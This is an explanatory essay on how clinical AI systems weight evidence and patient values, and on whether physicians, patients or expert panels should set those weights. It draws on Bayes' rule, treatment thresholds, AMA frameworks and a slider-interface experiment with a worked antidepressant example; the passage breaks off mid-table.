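# Who decides how evidence is weighted when physicians use clinical AI

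## How a clinical AI system weighs evidence

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a prediction, ranking or recommendation about a particular patient. It might estimate the chance that a breathless patient has a blood clot in the lung, or rank several cancer treatments by how likely they are to help. It has to combine conflicting evidence, such as a fast heart rate, a normal X-ray and a trial whose participants were much younger than the patient, and every way of combining it gives some items more weight than others. Physicians have always weighed evidence, mostly in their heads. Software now does part of this, so somebody has to decide, in advance or at the bedside, what the weights should be.

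In the American Medical Association (AMA)'s *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, published in March 2026, 72% of responding US physicians reported using at least one AI tool in practice. The 81% figure in headlines also includes physicians who were unsure what their practice offers. Of all respondents, 39% reported using AI for summaries of research and standards of care, and 17% reported using it for help with diagnosis.

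Getting from a patient's record to a recommendation takes five steps. The system, or the people who built it, must choose which findings and studies to count, decide how much each one changes the probability of disease, predict the outcomes of each option, decide how much each outcome matters, and apply a rule to choose which option to recommend.

### Which findings and studies count

Choosing what to count is easy to overlook because it leaves no number behind, but a finding left out of the calculation has a weight of zero. Funer and Wiesing (2024) point out in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support* that if nobody measured something, it does not exist for an AI system that learns from the records, however much it matters to the patient.

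O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, describes an agreement that lets OpenEvidence, an AI platform for physicians, use everything in the JAMA Network's medical journals to inform its answers. This probably improves the answers, but it also means that a content deal helps determine which studies the platform uses to answer a physician's question.

A system can also make a diagnosis before it has enough evidence. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) tested large language models (LLMs, programs that produce text after training on vast amounts of it) on cases where evidence arrived turn by turn and the model could submit one of ten diagnoses at any point. The models often submitted before the evidence was sufficient. In cases where an early answer had been wrong, supplying the missing evidence made the correct diagnosis the model's top candidate 49%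 to 78% of the time, depending on the model. A large share of these errors therefore came from answering too early, and better interpretation of the early findings would not necessarily have prevented them.

### How far a finding moves the probability

Evidential weight is how far a finding or study should shift the estimate of what is true or likely for this patient. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, gives it an exact meaning. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is so divided by the probability that it is not. A 20% chance of disease is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 1 to 4. *Bayes at the Bedside* sets out the rule in this form:

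post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a finding is its probability in people who have the disease divided by its probability in people who do not. A ratio above 1 raises the probability of disease, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of 1 leaves it unchanged. For a positive test result, the ratio equals the test's sensitivity divided by one minus its specificity. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative.

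Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, uses the example of a blood test for prostate cancer with 72% sensitivity and 93% specificity, which gives a positive result a likelihood ratio of about 10. For an 80-year-old man whose prior probability (the estimate before the test) is 80%, a positive result raises the probability to about 98%. For a 25-year-old with a prior of 0.5%, the same result leaves it below 5%. The result has the same evidential weight for both men, and the final probabilities differ because their priors do.

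A finding's likelihood ratio can vary from one group of patients to another, though textbooks sometimes present it as fixed. Habibzadeh cites a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity tended to fall as the disease became more common among the people tested. If the specificity of the prostate test dropped from 93% to 86%, its likelihood ratio would fall by half. Someone therefore has to judge how well a published ratio applies to a particular patient.

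Two clinical AI systems can both apply Bayes' rule correctly and reach different probabilities because they weigh the same finding differently. Suppose a patient has a 20% prior probability of a disease, or odds of 1 to 4. If one system gives a finding a likelihood ratio of 4, the odds become 1 to 1 and the probability rises to 50%. If the other discounts the finding to a ratio of 2, perhaps because the study behind it enrolled much sicker patients, the odds become 1 to 2 and the probability rises to only 33%.

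### From a probability to a decision

Evidence makes a disease more or less probable, but a physician either starts a treatment or does not. Physicians can turn that probability into a decision by using a treatment threshold, the probability of disease above which treating is better than not treating. According to *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, Pauker and Kassirer introduced the idea to medicine in 1975.

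Suppose that no further test is available. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, meaning how much better that person fares with treatment than without it. Let H be the net harm of treating someone who does not have it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment offers an expected gain of p × B against an expected loss of (1 − p) × H. These balance at

p* = H / (H + B)

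and above that point treatment is the better bet. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two clinical extremes. Malaria can kill quickly, so clinicians may treat it even when it is not very probable, whereas they want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

If the ratio of H to B in the illustrative case is 2 to 3, the treatment threshold is 2/5, or 40%. The system that estimated a 50% probability of disease therefore recommends treatment, and the one that estimated 33% does not. Both recommendations assume the same severity of disease and the same unpleasantness of treatment, so they differ only because the systems weighted the evidence differently.

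For another patient with an identical record, the ratio of H to B is 3 to 2, so the threshold is 60% and neither estimate justifies treatment.

Two patients with identical records can have different thresholds because they may weigh the harms of treatment differently. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) adds to the threshold formula a term for how heavily the patient counts a harm of treatment relative to the outcome that treatment is meant to prevent. For example, a drug might cause a serious bleed in 2 of every 100 people who take it and prevent 5 strokes in every 100 people who have the disease. For a patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a stroke, H is 2 and B is 5 − 2 = 3, so the threshold is 40%. For a patient who thinks a bleed is one and a half times as bad, H is 3 and B is 5 − 3 = 2, so the threshold is 60%, even though the trial results are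 the same.

That multiplier is a value weight, which is how much an outcome, such as survival or a side effect, counts in the choice. The bleeding rate and the stroke rate are predictions. H and B combine predictions with value weights, so a system can display a threshold without anyone noticing that it includes a judgment about how much bleeding matters. Clinicians call a choice preference-sensitive when the best option depends on how the patient values the outcomes. This choice is preference-sensitive at an estimate of 50%, because one patient should take the drug and the other should not, but at 33% both should decline it. The evidential weight therefore also determines whether the patients' different values affect the choice.

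The formula assumes that the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent, but Djulbegovic and colleagues show that this assumption fails for a large class of problems. With recurrent blood clots, for instance, the event that defines the disease is also the event the treatment should prevent, so a careless calculation counts it twice. They also note that few clinicians use the model, partly because it has often produced thresholds implausibly far from the ones physicians act on. Other theorists have built versions around regret instead of expected benefit, so somebody also has to choose which rule for action to use.

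### Where the weights sit in four kinds of system

A points score is the easiest to inspect. The Wells score, for example, uses a patient's signs and symptoms to estimate the chance of a clot in the lung. The points are the evidential weights, and a physician who disagrees with one can see it. The value weights are harder to find because they are built into the cut-offs for deciding whether to treat. Many guidelines on recurrent clots label a five-year risk above 30% as high and one of 3% or less as low. Djulbegovic and colleagues found it unclear how those cut-offs were chosen.

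A trained predictor learns its evidential weights from correlations in past records between patients' data and a target, such as death within a year. It uses these correlations to give a probability for a new patient. A large model can have millions of learned parameters, and no single one specifies how much the heart rate counts. Developers introduce value weights when they choose the target and the cut-off. A developer who sets an alarm to minimise the total number of errors treats a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad, even if unintentionally. Rankings also contain value weights. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship* (Sauerbrei, Kerasidou and colleagues, 2023) describes how IBM's Watson system ranked treatments by statistics on disease-free survival. A patient who would give up a few months of survival to avoid a harsh treatment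 would want a different ranking.

When a system is trained to maximise a reward, its designers write down the value weights before training. They assign a number, the reward, to what happens to patients, and the training process searches for the treatment decisions that collect the most reward over time. If the reward is one point for survival to 90 days and nothing for anything else, months of nausea don't reduce it, and evidence about nausea can affect the recommendation only by helping to predict death. Training sets the evidential weights implicitly, much as it does in a predictor. The system also has no separate threshold to inspect, since it recommends whichever action has the highest expected reward.

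The newest kind is the language-model agent, a decision-support system that also gathers information or acts by itself. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) gives the example of an agent that optimises a patient's blood thinners. The agent can retrieve guidelines, assess the bleeding risk, check for drug interactions and recommend a monitoring schedule. All five steps from record to recommendation may happen inside one stretch of generated text, and nobody can read the evidence weights directly, so researchers have to infer them from what the model does.

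Studies so far have found that language models misjudge the weight of evidence in different directions. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) added new findings to respiratory cases and recorded how the models' predicted risk changed. Neutral information had no effect and redundant information had almost none, as it should. But strong evidence that a patient was getting worse moved the estimates more than strong evidence of improvement, even after an adjustment for how much room each estimate had to move. When the evidence was subtle, signs of improvement had the slightly larger effect. *BayesBench* (2026) compared models' probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule and found that larger models' probabilities were too extreme, though it also cites earlier work in which models systematically discounted evidence. If both results hold, no single correction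 factor will correct the weights.

Designers can make part of the process explicit. *MedClarify* (2026) presents an agent that asks follow-up questions, applies Bayes' rule to each answer, and then smooths the resulting probabilities so that no diagnosis becomes too dominant. This smoothing reduces the weight of the evidence. With two candidate diagnoses, for example, a moderate setting could turn 94% into 80%. Critics can find this adjustment because it is a distinct step in the design.

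Value weights are harder to determine. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave four models stylised diagnosis problems and asked separately for the probability of disease and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They then calculated which ratio between the harm of a missed case and the harm of a false alarm best explained the decisions. This ratio is equivalent to a probability threshold. Leaving deferral aside, a model that treats a missed case as one and a half times as bad as a false alarm will diagnose disease when it puts the probability above 40%.

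The researchers also asked the models to state their own ratios. For GPT-5 on its high reasoning setting, the stated ratios matched 58% of its decisions, while the inferred ratios matched about 75%. On the minimal setting, the figures were 24% and 82%. The inferred ratios had an advantage because the researchers fitted them to those same decisions, but adjusting only two ratios can hardly explain so wide a gap. Asking a model for its value weights therefore looks like a poor way to learn them. Instructing it to adopt particular weights worked somewhat better. Its decisions usually moved in the right direction, though often by the wrong amount, and in a minority of settings they moved in the wrong direction.

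Different models also start from different defaults. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) had four models rate the aggressiveness of their own recommendations from 1 to 5. Without a stated patient preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2.0. When Basu stated the patient's preference, every model's output acknowledged it, and the ratings shifted on average by 13% to 27% of the largest possible shift. A small shift is not necessarily a fault, because some preferences should not change a recommendation much. The experiment used only two patient cases, too few to rank the models, but it suggests that a hospital choosing between products may also be choosing between value weights that the products' labels don't mention.

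### Who might set the weights

Clinical autonomy is a physician's freedom to decide on diagnosis and treatment by professional judgement. Funer and Wiesing argue that physicians have this freedom in order to serve patients, who differ in ways that general rules cannot fully cover. In their view, it does not entitle physicians to recommend something that makes no medical sense, and they would accept limits on it if another arrangement served patients better. *The Perceived Influence of AI on the Craftsmanship of Physicians* (2026) likewise places this freedom within professional standards and accountability. Several physicians interviewed for the paper worried that AI recommendations might come to be treated as the norm, leaving them less room to deviate.

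In shared decision-making, the clinician contributes medical knowledge, the patient contributes aims and preferences, and they choose together. On a simple reading, the physician in the illustrative case would supply the likelihood ratio and the patient would supply the balance of H to B, though real choices rarely divide so neatly. There is also serious dispute about whether the two kinds of weight can be separated at all.

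The physician could set the weights given to evidence case by case, raising a discounted likelihood ratio from 2 back to 4 when the reason for the discount does not apply to the patient. The patient could set the weights, or at least those for how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke. A panel of experts could fix them in advance for everyone, as guideline committees already do with cut-offs. Or the AI system could apply the weights it has learned, without anyone revising them for the individual patient.

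## The view that the physician should set the weights

The case for the physician rests on what physicians know about the patient. A developer who discounts a finding because the study behind it enrolled much sicker people may be right about most patients, but the physician can see that this patient is as sick as the people in the study. The physician can also ask how the patient feels about a bleed compared with a stroke, and then has to combine the answer with the evidence to make a recommendation.

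Funer and Wiesing, medical ethicists at the University of Tübingen, defend this view but limit the physician's freedom. In their account, the purpose of medicine is to promote the patient's health and well-being while respecting the patient's autonomy and rights. The physician's freedom to depart from general rules is justified only as a means to that end. The patient's autonomy includes the freedom to refuse a treatment for a bad reason, or for no reason, because it is the patient's life, but a physician must have a good reason to recommend one.

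Funer and Wiesing want physicians to respond to differences in patients' characteristics, preferences and abilities, but they do not want recommendations to vary because of flaws in the decision-making process or how insurers pay for treatment. By this standard, a physician may restore a likelihood ratio because the patient resembles the people in the trial, but not because the ratio leads to a treatment that is familiar or profitable.

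Funer and Wiesing accept that if AI support demonstrably leads to better decisions for patients, physicians have no right to ignore it, even where it narrows their discretion. Physicians may still reject a particular recommendation, and sometimes should, when they have arguments that it is not the best one for the patient. But their authority to set the weights then depends on whether it leads to better decisions, and they could lose it if evidence showed that it did not. The exception is freedom of conscience, such as the freedom to decline to perform an abortion, which Funer and Wiesing treat as the physician's own and do not expect AI to affect.

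### What a physician needs in order to reweigh

Permission to change a weight does little for a physician who cannot tell what the weight is. Funer and Wiesing name information, competence and voluntariness as three conditions for exercising autonomy with an AI system.

Before a tool reaches the clinic, physicians need a reliable evaluation of its training data and of the evidence that it benefits patients. They then need enough detail about a recommendation to judge whether it suits the patient. Funer and Wiesing do not think this requires fully understanding how the system works, since evidence-based medicine already judges treatments by whether they help, not by whether anyone can explain why. Explanations matter when they let a physician rule out a known source of failure, such as training data that included few patients like the one being treated.

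To reweigh the evidence, though, a physician would need to know at least which findings and studies the system used and roughly how much each one counted. Physicians can see this in a points score but usually not in a large trained model. In June 2026 the AMA adopted a policy on this problem. It announced in *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* that it will work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for how decision-support tools attribute and explain their evidence.

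Competence is harder to supply. Funer and Wiesing borrow a list of skills from Sand and colleagues that includes knowing a tool's error rates, recognising output that makes no sense, and noticing how regular AI use affects one's own abilities. In March, the American Medical Association (2026) reported that 88% of the physicians it surveyed were already concerned about losing skills, particularly those with ten years or less in practice.

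When a guideline favours one treatment and an AI system recommends another, even a skilled physician may be unable to find out why they differ. Funer and Wiesing suggest that the physician may then see no option except to disclose both recommendations and let the patient choose which source to trust. The person with the least training in weighing evidence would then set the weights. A physician who disputes the AI system's recommendation may also be at a disadvantage. Funer and Wiesing cite experience outside healthcare that people who dispute an algorithm's output often have to produce far more and better evidence than went into it.

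They use "voluntariness" to mean that the institution leaves the physician really free to choose. This condition can fail even if the hospital doesn't order its staff to obey the software. A physician may follow a recommendation for fear of being sued for departing from it, or because the schedule leaves no time to check it, or because checking costs money. The AMA evidently considers the legal worry a real one, since in November 2026 it resolved to seek laws that would protect physicians who decline an AI recommendation, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*.

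A rushed physician using an opaque system may meet none of these conditions. In that case, Funer and Wiesing's argument does not support leaving the weights to the physician and changing nothing else. They warn against introducing AI on the assumption that a physician will review its output when the physician cannot do so properly.

### The profession's own position

The American Medical Association takes a less conditional position in *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, a framework it published in August 2026. The framework sets out five lasting responsibilities of physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. The Digital Medicine Society, a digital health nonprofit, supported the project and calls it an "initial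 framework" in *Defining the Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*.

The AMA's passage on clinical judgment makes physicians responsible for integrating evidence, dealing with uncertainty, balancing competing risks, and reaching decisions that reflect each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. This covers both evidential weights and value weights. Near the end, however, the AMA writes that "Patients define value." That sentence is about the goals of the health system, and the AMA does not explain how it fits with the physician's duty to balance risks for an individual. On a charitable reading, patients supply the value weights and physicians apply them.

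The AMA asserts these duties more than it argues for them. The first objective on the Digital Medicine Society's (2026) agenda for a working session in May was to articulate physicians' "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities". The participants therefore started by assuming that some responsibilities belong permanently to physicians, and their task was to identify them. The published framework keeps the word "enduring" and drops "non-delegable", though it is hard to know how significant that change is. The AMA has also insisted publicly that AI cannot replace physicians, as Axios reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). A professional association would be expected to say this, so it is weak evidence about what is good for patients. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports that an article in JAMA the same week argued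 that AI alone would probably outperform physicians at much of their cognitive work.

In October the AMA adopted a principle much closer to Funer and Wiesing's when it released a second framework, on AI agents that perform clinical functions. Its central principle, as Kallur quotes it in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, is that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance." A hospital would define what an agent may do, then widen or narrow that scope as it gathered evidence. The AMA applies the principle to software, but on Funer and Wiesing's account it should apply to physicians too, because physicians' authority over the weights also depends on whether it benefits patients.

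### What physicians say about autonomy

Researchers have mostly studied physicians' autonomy by asking physicians about it. *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Düvel and colleagues, 2025) screened 369 publications and found only seven qualitative studies on the subject. In five studies, participants worried that AI might erode their control over clinical decisions, and in most of those five they agreed that the physician should keep the final say. In four studies, participants thought AI could strengthen their control, especially for less experienced physicians, by confirming a decision or suggesting options they had not considered.

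Two of the seven studies touched on whether physicians want to adjust the tools themselves. In an Australian study, personalised features seemed likely to give physicians more control over their work. The 45 physicians in a study in Singapore and India did not think customisation was necessary. Only one of the seven research teams deliberately recruited physicians with experience of medical AI. The others showed participants descriptions or videos of systems they might use in the future.

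*Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* (Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with seven hospital physicians in Germany who had used an AI system for choosing antibiotics in sepsis. All seven thought that AI should not replace physicians as decision-makers, and most did not expect to lose clinical autonomy. A few said they would doubt their own competence if the system disagreed with them, while others said they would not. Some expected that savings from AI would lead to pressure on physicians to keep costs down, and one imagined health insurers arguing that physicians should listen to the AI. The interviews lasted about 20 minutes each, and the researchers' main aim was to test their questions, so they describe these findings as preliminary.

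Most of these physicians were talking about having the final say, which is different from controlling the weights. A physician who can override a recommendation has the final say even if the weights behind it are fixed and invisible. A hospital could also let physicians adjust every weight and then require them to follow the result. Interviews about who should decide therefore provide little evidence about whether physicians should set the weights. An experiment that varies only control over the weights, and keeps the final say the same, would provide more.

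### Three ways to present the same predictions

*Bridging algorithmic prediction and clinical agency* (Kleinerman, Benrimoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a small experiment with 28 physicians. The 22 who finished were 13 psychiatrists and 9 primary care physicians, mostly from Israel, the United States and Canada. Each physician read short descriptions of three patients, one each with mild, moderate and severe depression. For each patient, the physician first chose one of five antidepressants without help, then used a prototype decision-support system and chose again.

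All three designs of the system supplied each drug's probabilities of remission (the depression lifting), weight gain, sexual dysfunction and fatigue. One design showed the probabilities in charts and left the physician to combine them mentally. Another ranked the drugs using weights that three senior psychiatrists had agreed on. The third added sliders to this ranking display, so that the physician could set the weight of each outcome and watch the ranking change. Every physician used all three designs, each with a different patient, and the researchers randomised which design went with which patient. The physician could choose any drug with all three designs.

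| Design | Mean usefulness (1 to 5) | Physicians who reported changing their choice | Recorded changes of choice | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities alone | 3.27 | 54.5% | 26.3% | 405 seconds |
| Weights set by three psychiatrists | 3.41 | 36.4% | 15.8% | 321 seconds |
| Weights set by the physician | 4.18 | 59.1% | 33.3% | 356 seconds |

The physicians rated the sliders clearly more useful than either alternative, and they rated the panel's weights barely higher than the bare probabilities. The panel's three psychiatrists had read each patient's profile and agreed on weights for that case, so the low rating is hard to attribute to weights that ignored the patient. Kleinerman and colleagues think that the specialists resented other people doing what they regard as their own job, and one psychiatrist told them that weighing outcomes is "precisely the clinical work that psychiatrists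 should be doing". The physicians may also have simply disagreed with the panel.

Using the sliders did not take noticeably longer. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and the design with no weights to set had the longest average time, perhaps because combining twenty probabilities in one's head is slow.

### Setting the weights for Emma

Both ranking designs used a weighted sum. Each drug received a score, S, from its values on the four outcomes:

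S = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

Each v is the drug's predicted result on one outcome, converted to a common scale, and each w is that outcome's weight. The drug with the highest score comes first in the list.

The vignette with moderate depression shows how much can depend on the weights. "Emma" is a middle-aged professional with stress at work and passive suicidal thoughts, meaning that she thinks about being dead but has no intent or plan to kill herself. She is very concerned about sexual dysfunction and weight gain. For a simple calculation, score remission as its probability and each side effect as one minus its probability, so that higher is always better. (This is a simplification, and the prototype may have scaled the values differently.) Give each side effect a weight of 1 and remission a weight of w:

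S = (w × remission + (1 − weight gain) + (1 − sexual dysfunction) + (1 − fatigue)) / (w + 3)

| Drug | Remission | Weight gain | Sexual dysfunction | Fatigue | Score at w = 1 | Score at w = 5 | Score at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bupropion | 39% | 1.2% | 5% | 3% | **0.825** | 0.607 | 0.524 |
| Venlafaxine | 44% | 6.5% | 10% | 8% | 0.799 | **0.619** | 0.550 |
| Sertraline | 46% | 5% | 25% | 11% | 0.763 | 0.611 | **0.553** |
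| Escitalopram | 42% | 3% | 17% | 6% | 0.790 | 0.605 | 0.534 |
| Mirtazapine | 41% | 50% | 3% | 35% | 0.633 | 0.521 | 0.478 |

Bupropion leads when w is below about 3.1, venlafaxine leads from there to about 8.3, and sertraline leads above that. If 100 patients like Emma took venlafaxine instead of bupropion, 5 more would reach remission and there would be about 15 more cases of side effects, so the switch is worth making only for someone who thinks one remission outweighs about three side effects. Moving from venlafaxine to sertraline would add 2 remissions and 16 or 17 side effects, nearly all sexual, so each extra remission would have to outweigh more than eight side effects.

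These boundaries shift if the physician doubles the weights on sexual dysfunction and weight gain to reflect Emma's concerns. Bupropion then leads until w reaches about 5.1, and sertraline takes over only at 15. The predictions don't change, so two physicians who agree about all the evidence could still prescribe different drugs if one set w at 4 and the other at 6. Funer and Wiesing would not object if the difference came from what each physician had learned about Emma, but they think discretion should not produce differences that come from physicians' own feelings about side effects.

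The sliders also control only the value weights, not the model's predictions. A physician who suspects that the model overstates sertraline's sexual side effects for a patient like Emma can enter that opinion only by turning down the weight on sexual dysfunction, which would misrepresent how much Emma cares about it. Small errors in the predictions matter too. If sertraline's true chance of remission were 47% instead of 46%, it would overtake venlafaxine at a w of 5.5, not 8.3.

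Choosing a common scale for the outcomes also requires a judgment. Another standard method is to rescale each outcome so that the worst of the five drugs scores 0 and the best scores 1. The spread in remission, from 39% to 46%, would then count for as much as the spread in weight gain, from 1.2% to 50%. With all four weights equal, venlafaxine would rank first instead of bupropion. A physician who set every slider to the same position would therefore get a different drug depending on which scale the developers had chosen. Anything missing from the list of outcomes has a weight of zero, and in Emma's case that includes how dangerous each drug is in an overdose.

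Kleinerman and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. Their formula assumes that the outcomes are independent and that every percentage point counts the same. Real preferences may have cut-offs. For example, a patient may hardly mind a 5% risk of weight gain but refuse any drug with a 50% risk. Preferences may also interact, as when a patient can bear fatigue alone but not alongside weight gain. The researchers add that turning a patient's priorities into numbers may oversimplify shared decision-making, and that some clinicians may not be able to do it.

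### How far the experiment supports the view

The usefulness ratings are the study's strongest result, though they show only that physicians like the slider design. The difference between the designs was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but Kleinerman and colleagues used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which treats all the ratings as independent even though each physician supplied three. If some physicians rate everything high and others rate everything low, treating the ratings as independent is more likely to hide a difference than to create one, so the preference for sliders could well remain significant under a better test.

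The figures for revised choices are much shakier. Kleinerman and colleagues had a first choice on record for 84.8% of the 66 cases, or 56, and the percentages fit 5 changes out of 19 with probabilities alone, 3 out of 19 with the panel's weights, and 6 out of 18 with the sliders. The gap between the panel and the sliders therefore comes down to three decisions. The paper reports no significance test for it. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.27, meaning that a gap at least as unlikely as this one would appear more than a quarter of the time even if the design made no difference. (That calculation also ignores the fact that the same physicians appear in both groups.)

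The physicians' own reports do not match these records and are a poor guide to what they did. When asked whether they had changed their choice, physicians answered yes 33 times out of 66, but the records show only 14 changes. Even if they had changed their choice in all ten cases without a recorded first choice, the total would be 24. Some may have answered yes when the system influenced their thinking but did not change the prescription.

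Kleinerman and colleagues interpret the low revision rate under the panel's weights as a sign that experts dismiss advice when someone else has set the rules. That may be true, but the rate would also be low if the panel's ranking tended to put the physician's own first choice at the top, because the physician would then have nothing to revise.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows whether the revised choices were better. The patients were fictional, so there were no outcomes to measure, and the researchers had constructed the probabilities from the literature and expert opinion to resemble a model's output. A physician who changes drugs after moving a slider may have noticed a risk that matters to the patient, or may have been swayed by a bar chart. A suitable choice of w puts any of three drugs first for Emma, so a physician could also adjust the sliders until the drug he or she already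 had in mind came first. One participant said that the sliders had confirmed the decision and increased his or her confidence, but this doesn't show that the decision was right. Only experiments with a known correct answer or real patients can establish whether physicians' adjustments improve on a system's output.

The researchers also collected their data between June and August 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, and a physician who now discusses a case with a language model may want something other than sliders. Some of the authors list an affiliation with Aifred Health, a Montreal company that develops AI to support the treatment of depression, so they may have had a commercial interest in physicians finding such tools useful. The ratings could still be accurate, but they come from 22 volunteers recruited mainly through professional networks, and a larger study by an independent group would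 be more useful than further analysis of this one.

One of the three participants interviewed after the study, a primary care physician, preferred the panel's weights to the sliders because "it felt like magic", and asked what the point of the AI was if physicians had to set the weights themselves. Even when they do, the system still predicts the outcomes and does the arithmetic, neither of which a physician can easily do in a short appointment, and leaves the physician to judge how much each outcome matters. This arrangement works better for a psychiatrist who chooses antidepressants every day than for a family doctor who has no particular basis for saying whether remission should count three or six times as much as fatigue. If the family doctor guesses, Emma's prescription depends on the guess. Funer and Wiesing's competence condition applies to setting weights as much as to reading an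 AI system's output, and a physician who does not meet it might serve the patient better by starting from the panel's weights and changing them only for a reason.

The interviews also included a complaint that expert-set weights "are no substitute for engaging patients in their own care". Kleinerman and colleagues treat this as support for the sliders, which they suggest physician and patient could set together. However, no patient took part in the experiment, and the same complaint applies to a physician who sets the sliders alone. Emma will live with the side effects, which is a reason to let her set at least some of the weights.

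## The view that the patient should set the weights

Emma's physician could know every probability exactly and still choose the wrong drug for her, because the probabilities do not show how much a loss of sexual function would matter to her. On this view, patients should set the value weights in preference-sensitive decisions because they will live with the outcomes. People who know the research should still set the evidential weights, since being the patient gives Emma no special insight into the likelihood ratio of a blood test.

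Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, defend the view on grounds of both benefit and autonomy. To show that benefit depends on priorities, they imagine Hal and Sal, who are equally ill with cancer and have three weeks to live. Chemotherapy would give each another six months, but with a great deal of suffering. Hal has settled his affairs. Sal's daughter will give birth in six months and Sal wants to be there, so chemotherapy plausibly benefits Sal and harms Hal. Even a physician who cares only about patients' well-being therefore has to find out their priorities.

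This argument supports using the patient's weights, but it doesn't require the patient to set them, since an observant physician or a spouse might estimate them well. The argument from autonomy tries to show why the patient should decide. Muralidharan and colleagues describe a physician who recommends a treatment without discussing it and tells the patient to trust him because he has known her for thirty years. He is right about what suits her, and she has good reason to believe him. Muralidharan and colleagues still find his conduct authoritarian because he has taken over a decision about her body. The example is persuasive largely because he never asked her, and it would be much less persuasive if she had told him to choose.

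Shared decision-making has a similar basis. Elwyn and colleagues, cited by Sauerbrei and colleagues, argue that it depends on accepting that individual self-determination is a good.

A physician who skips this discussion may or may not be paternalistic, depending on the definition. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines paternalism as acting in people's best interests against their expressed preference, but a patient whom nobody has asked may not have expressed one. The paper also uses the word more broadly when it warns that AI could bring paternalism back by relying on its programmers' values and ignoring the patient's. In that sense, a physician who sets Emma's sliders without consulting her is as paternalistic as software with fixed weights, though Emma can at least ask the physician for reasons.

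### McDougall's case against ranking by survival

The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made the best-known version of this argument in *Computer knows best?* (2019), which discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that ranked cancer treatments by disease-free survival. She objects that the ranking serves one goal, which she describes as maximising lifespan, whether or not the patient shares it. She adds that nothing in the system prompts the doctor or patient to notice that a value judgment has been made, so the top treatment can look like the correct answer. Her description of the goal is slightly inaccurate, because disease-free survival measures time alive without the cancer returning, and a treatment can improve it without lengthening life. If anything, this helps her case, since a patient could easily misunderstand what the ranking is based on.

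McDougall thinks the patient's values should drive the ranking, and that discussing them in reaction to a finished list makes them secondary. She considers and rejects the reply that the list is only advice. According to that reply, the patient's values could come in once the list was on the screen, because Watson also gave clinicians information about side effects such as vomiting and anaemia.

She offers no evidence that the order of the list changes what patients choose, but Emma's five antidepressants show how it could. Bupropion ranks last by remission alone, the nearest equivalent of ranking by survival, but first when remission and the three side effects count equally, point for point. In a short appointment, physician and patient may not get to the fifth drug on a list.

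McDougall asks for "value-flexible" systems, which would let each patient's values determine the ranking. Designers already had a method for building human values into technology, called value-sensitive design, but she found that they mostly used it for values that a whole community shares. Her closest precedent is an urban planning simulation. Its designers expected users to disagree, so they favoured no set of values in advance and let each party judge the alternatives by its own stated values. McDougall leaves open how a medical version would work, including what should happen when the doctor and patient disagree or when the patient's priorities change as an illness progresses.

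Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, mostly refine her argument. They use the philosopher Jonathan Pugh's account of autonomy to separate two ways Watson might affect patients. The way it presents results might affect decisional autonomy, roughly the ability to reach a decision that reflects one's own beliefs and values. For example, a ranking by survival could mislead Sal about which treatment suits her. The way Watson produces knowledge might affect practical autonomy, roughly the ability to act on such a decision. If its sources never covered a gentler treatment, Sal might not be offered it.

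Debrabander and Mertes make a more useful contribution when they propose testing Watson's effect on autonomy by measuring value-congruence, which is how well the treatment a patient chooses matches what the patient says matters. Researchers who study patient decision aids already measure this. If patients chose treatments that matched their values as often with Watson as without it, McDougall's worry would be much weaker. But the test can't settle everything, because the physician who has known his patient for thirty years would pass it without ever consulting her.

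### How a decision aid turns answers into a ranking

A patient decision aid explains the options and their likely outcomes, and many aids also help the patient work out which outcomes matter most. Van Til, Peay and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Quantitative Health Preference Methods to Support Value Clarification*, describe several ways to get numerical weights from patients. In swing weighting, one of the clearest, the developers first list the outcomes on which the options differ, making sure that none overlap so that no effect is counted twice. For each outcome, they show the patient the worst and best results among the options. The patient ranks the outcomes by how much the change from worst to best matters, gives the most important change 100 points, and scores the others relative to it. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights.

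Emma might answer as follows.

| Outcome | Worst of the five drugs | Best of the five drugs | Emma's points | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight gain | 50% | 1.2% | 100 | 40% |
| Sexual dysfunction | 25% | 3% | 80 | 32% |
| Remission | 39% | 46% | 50 | 20% |
| Fatigue | 35% | 3% | 20 | 8% |

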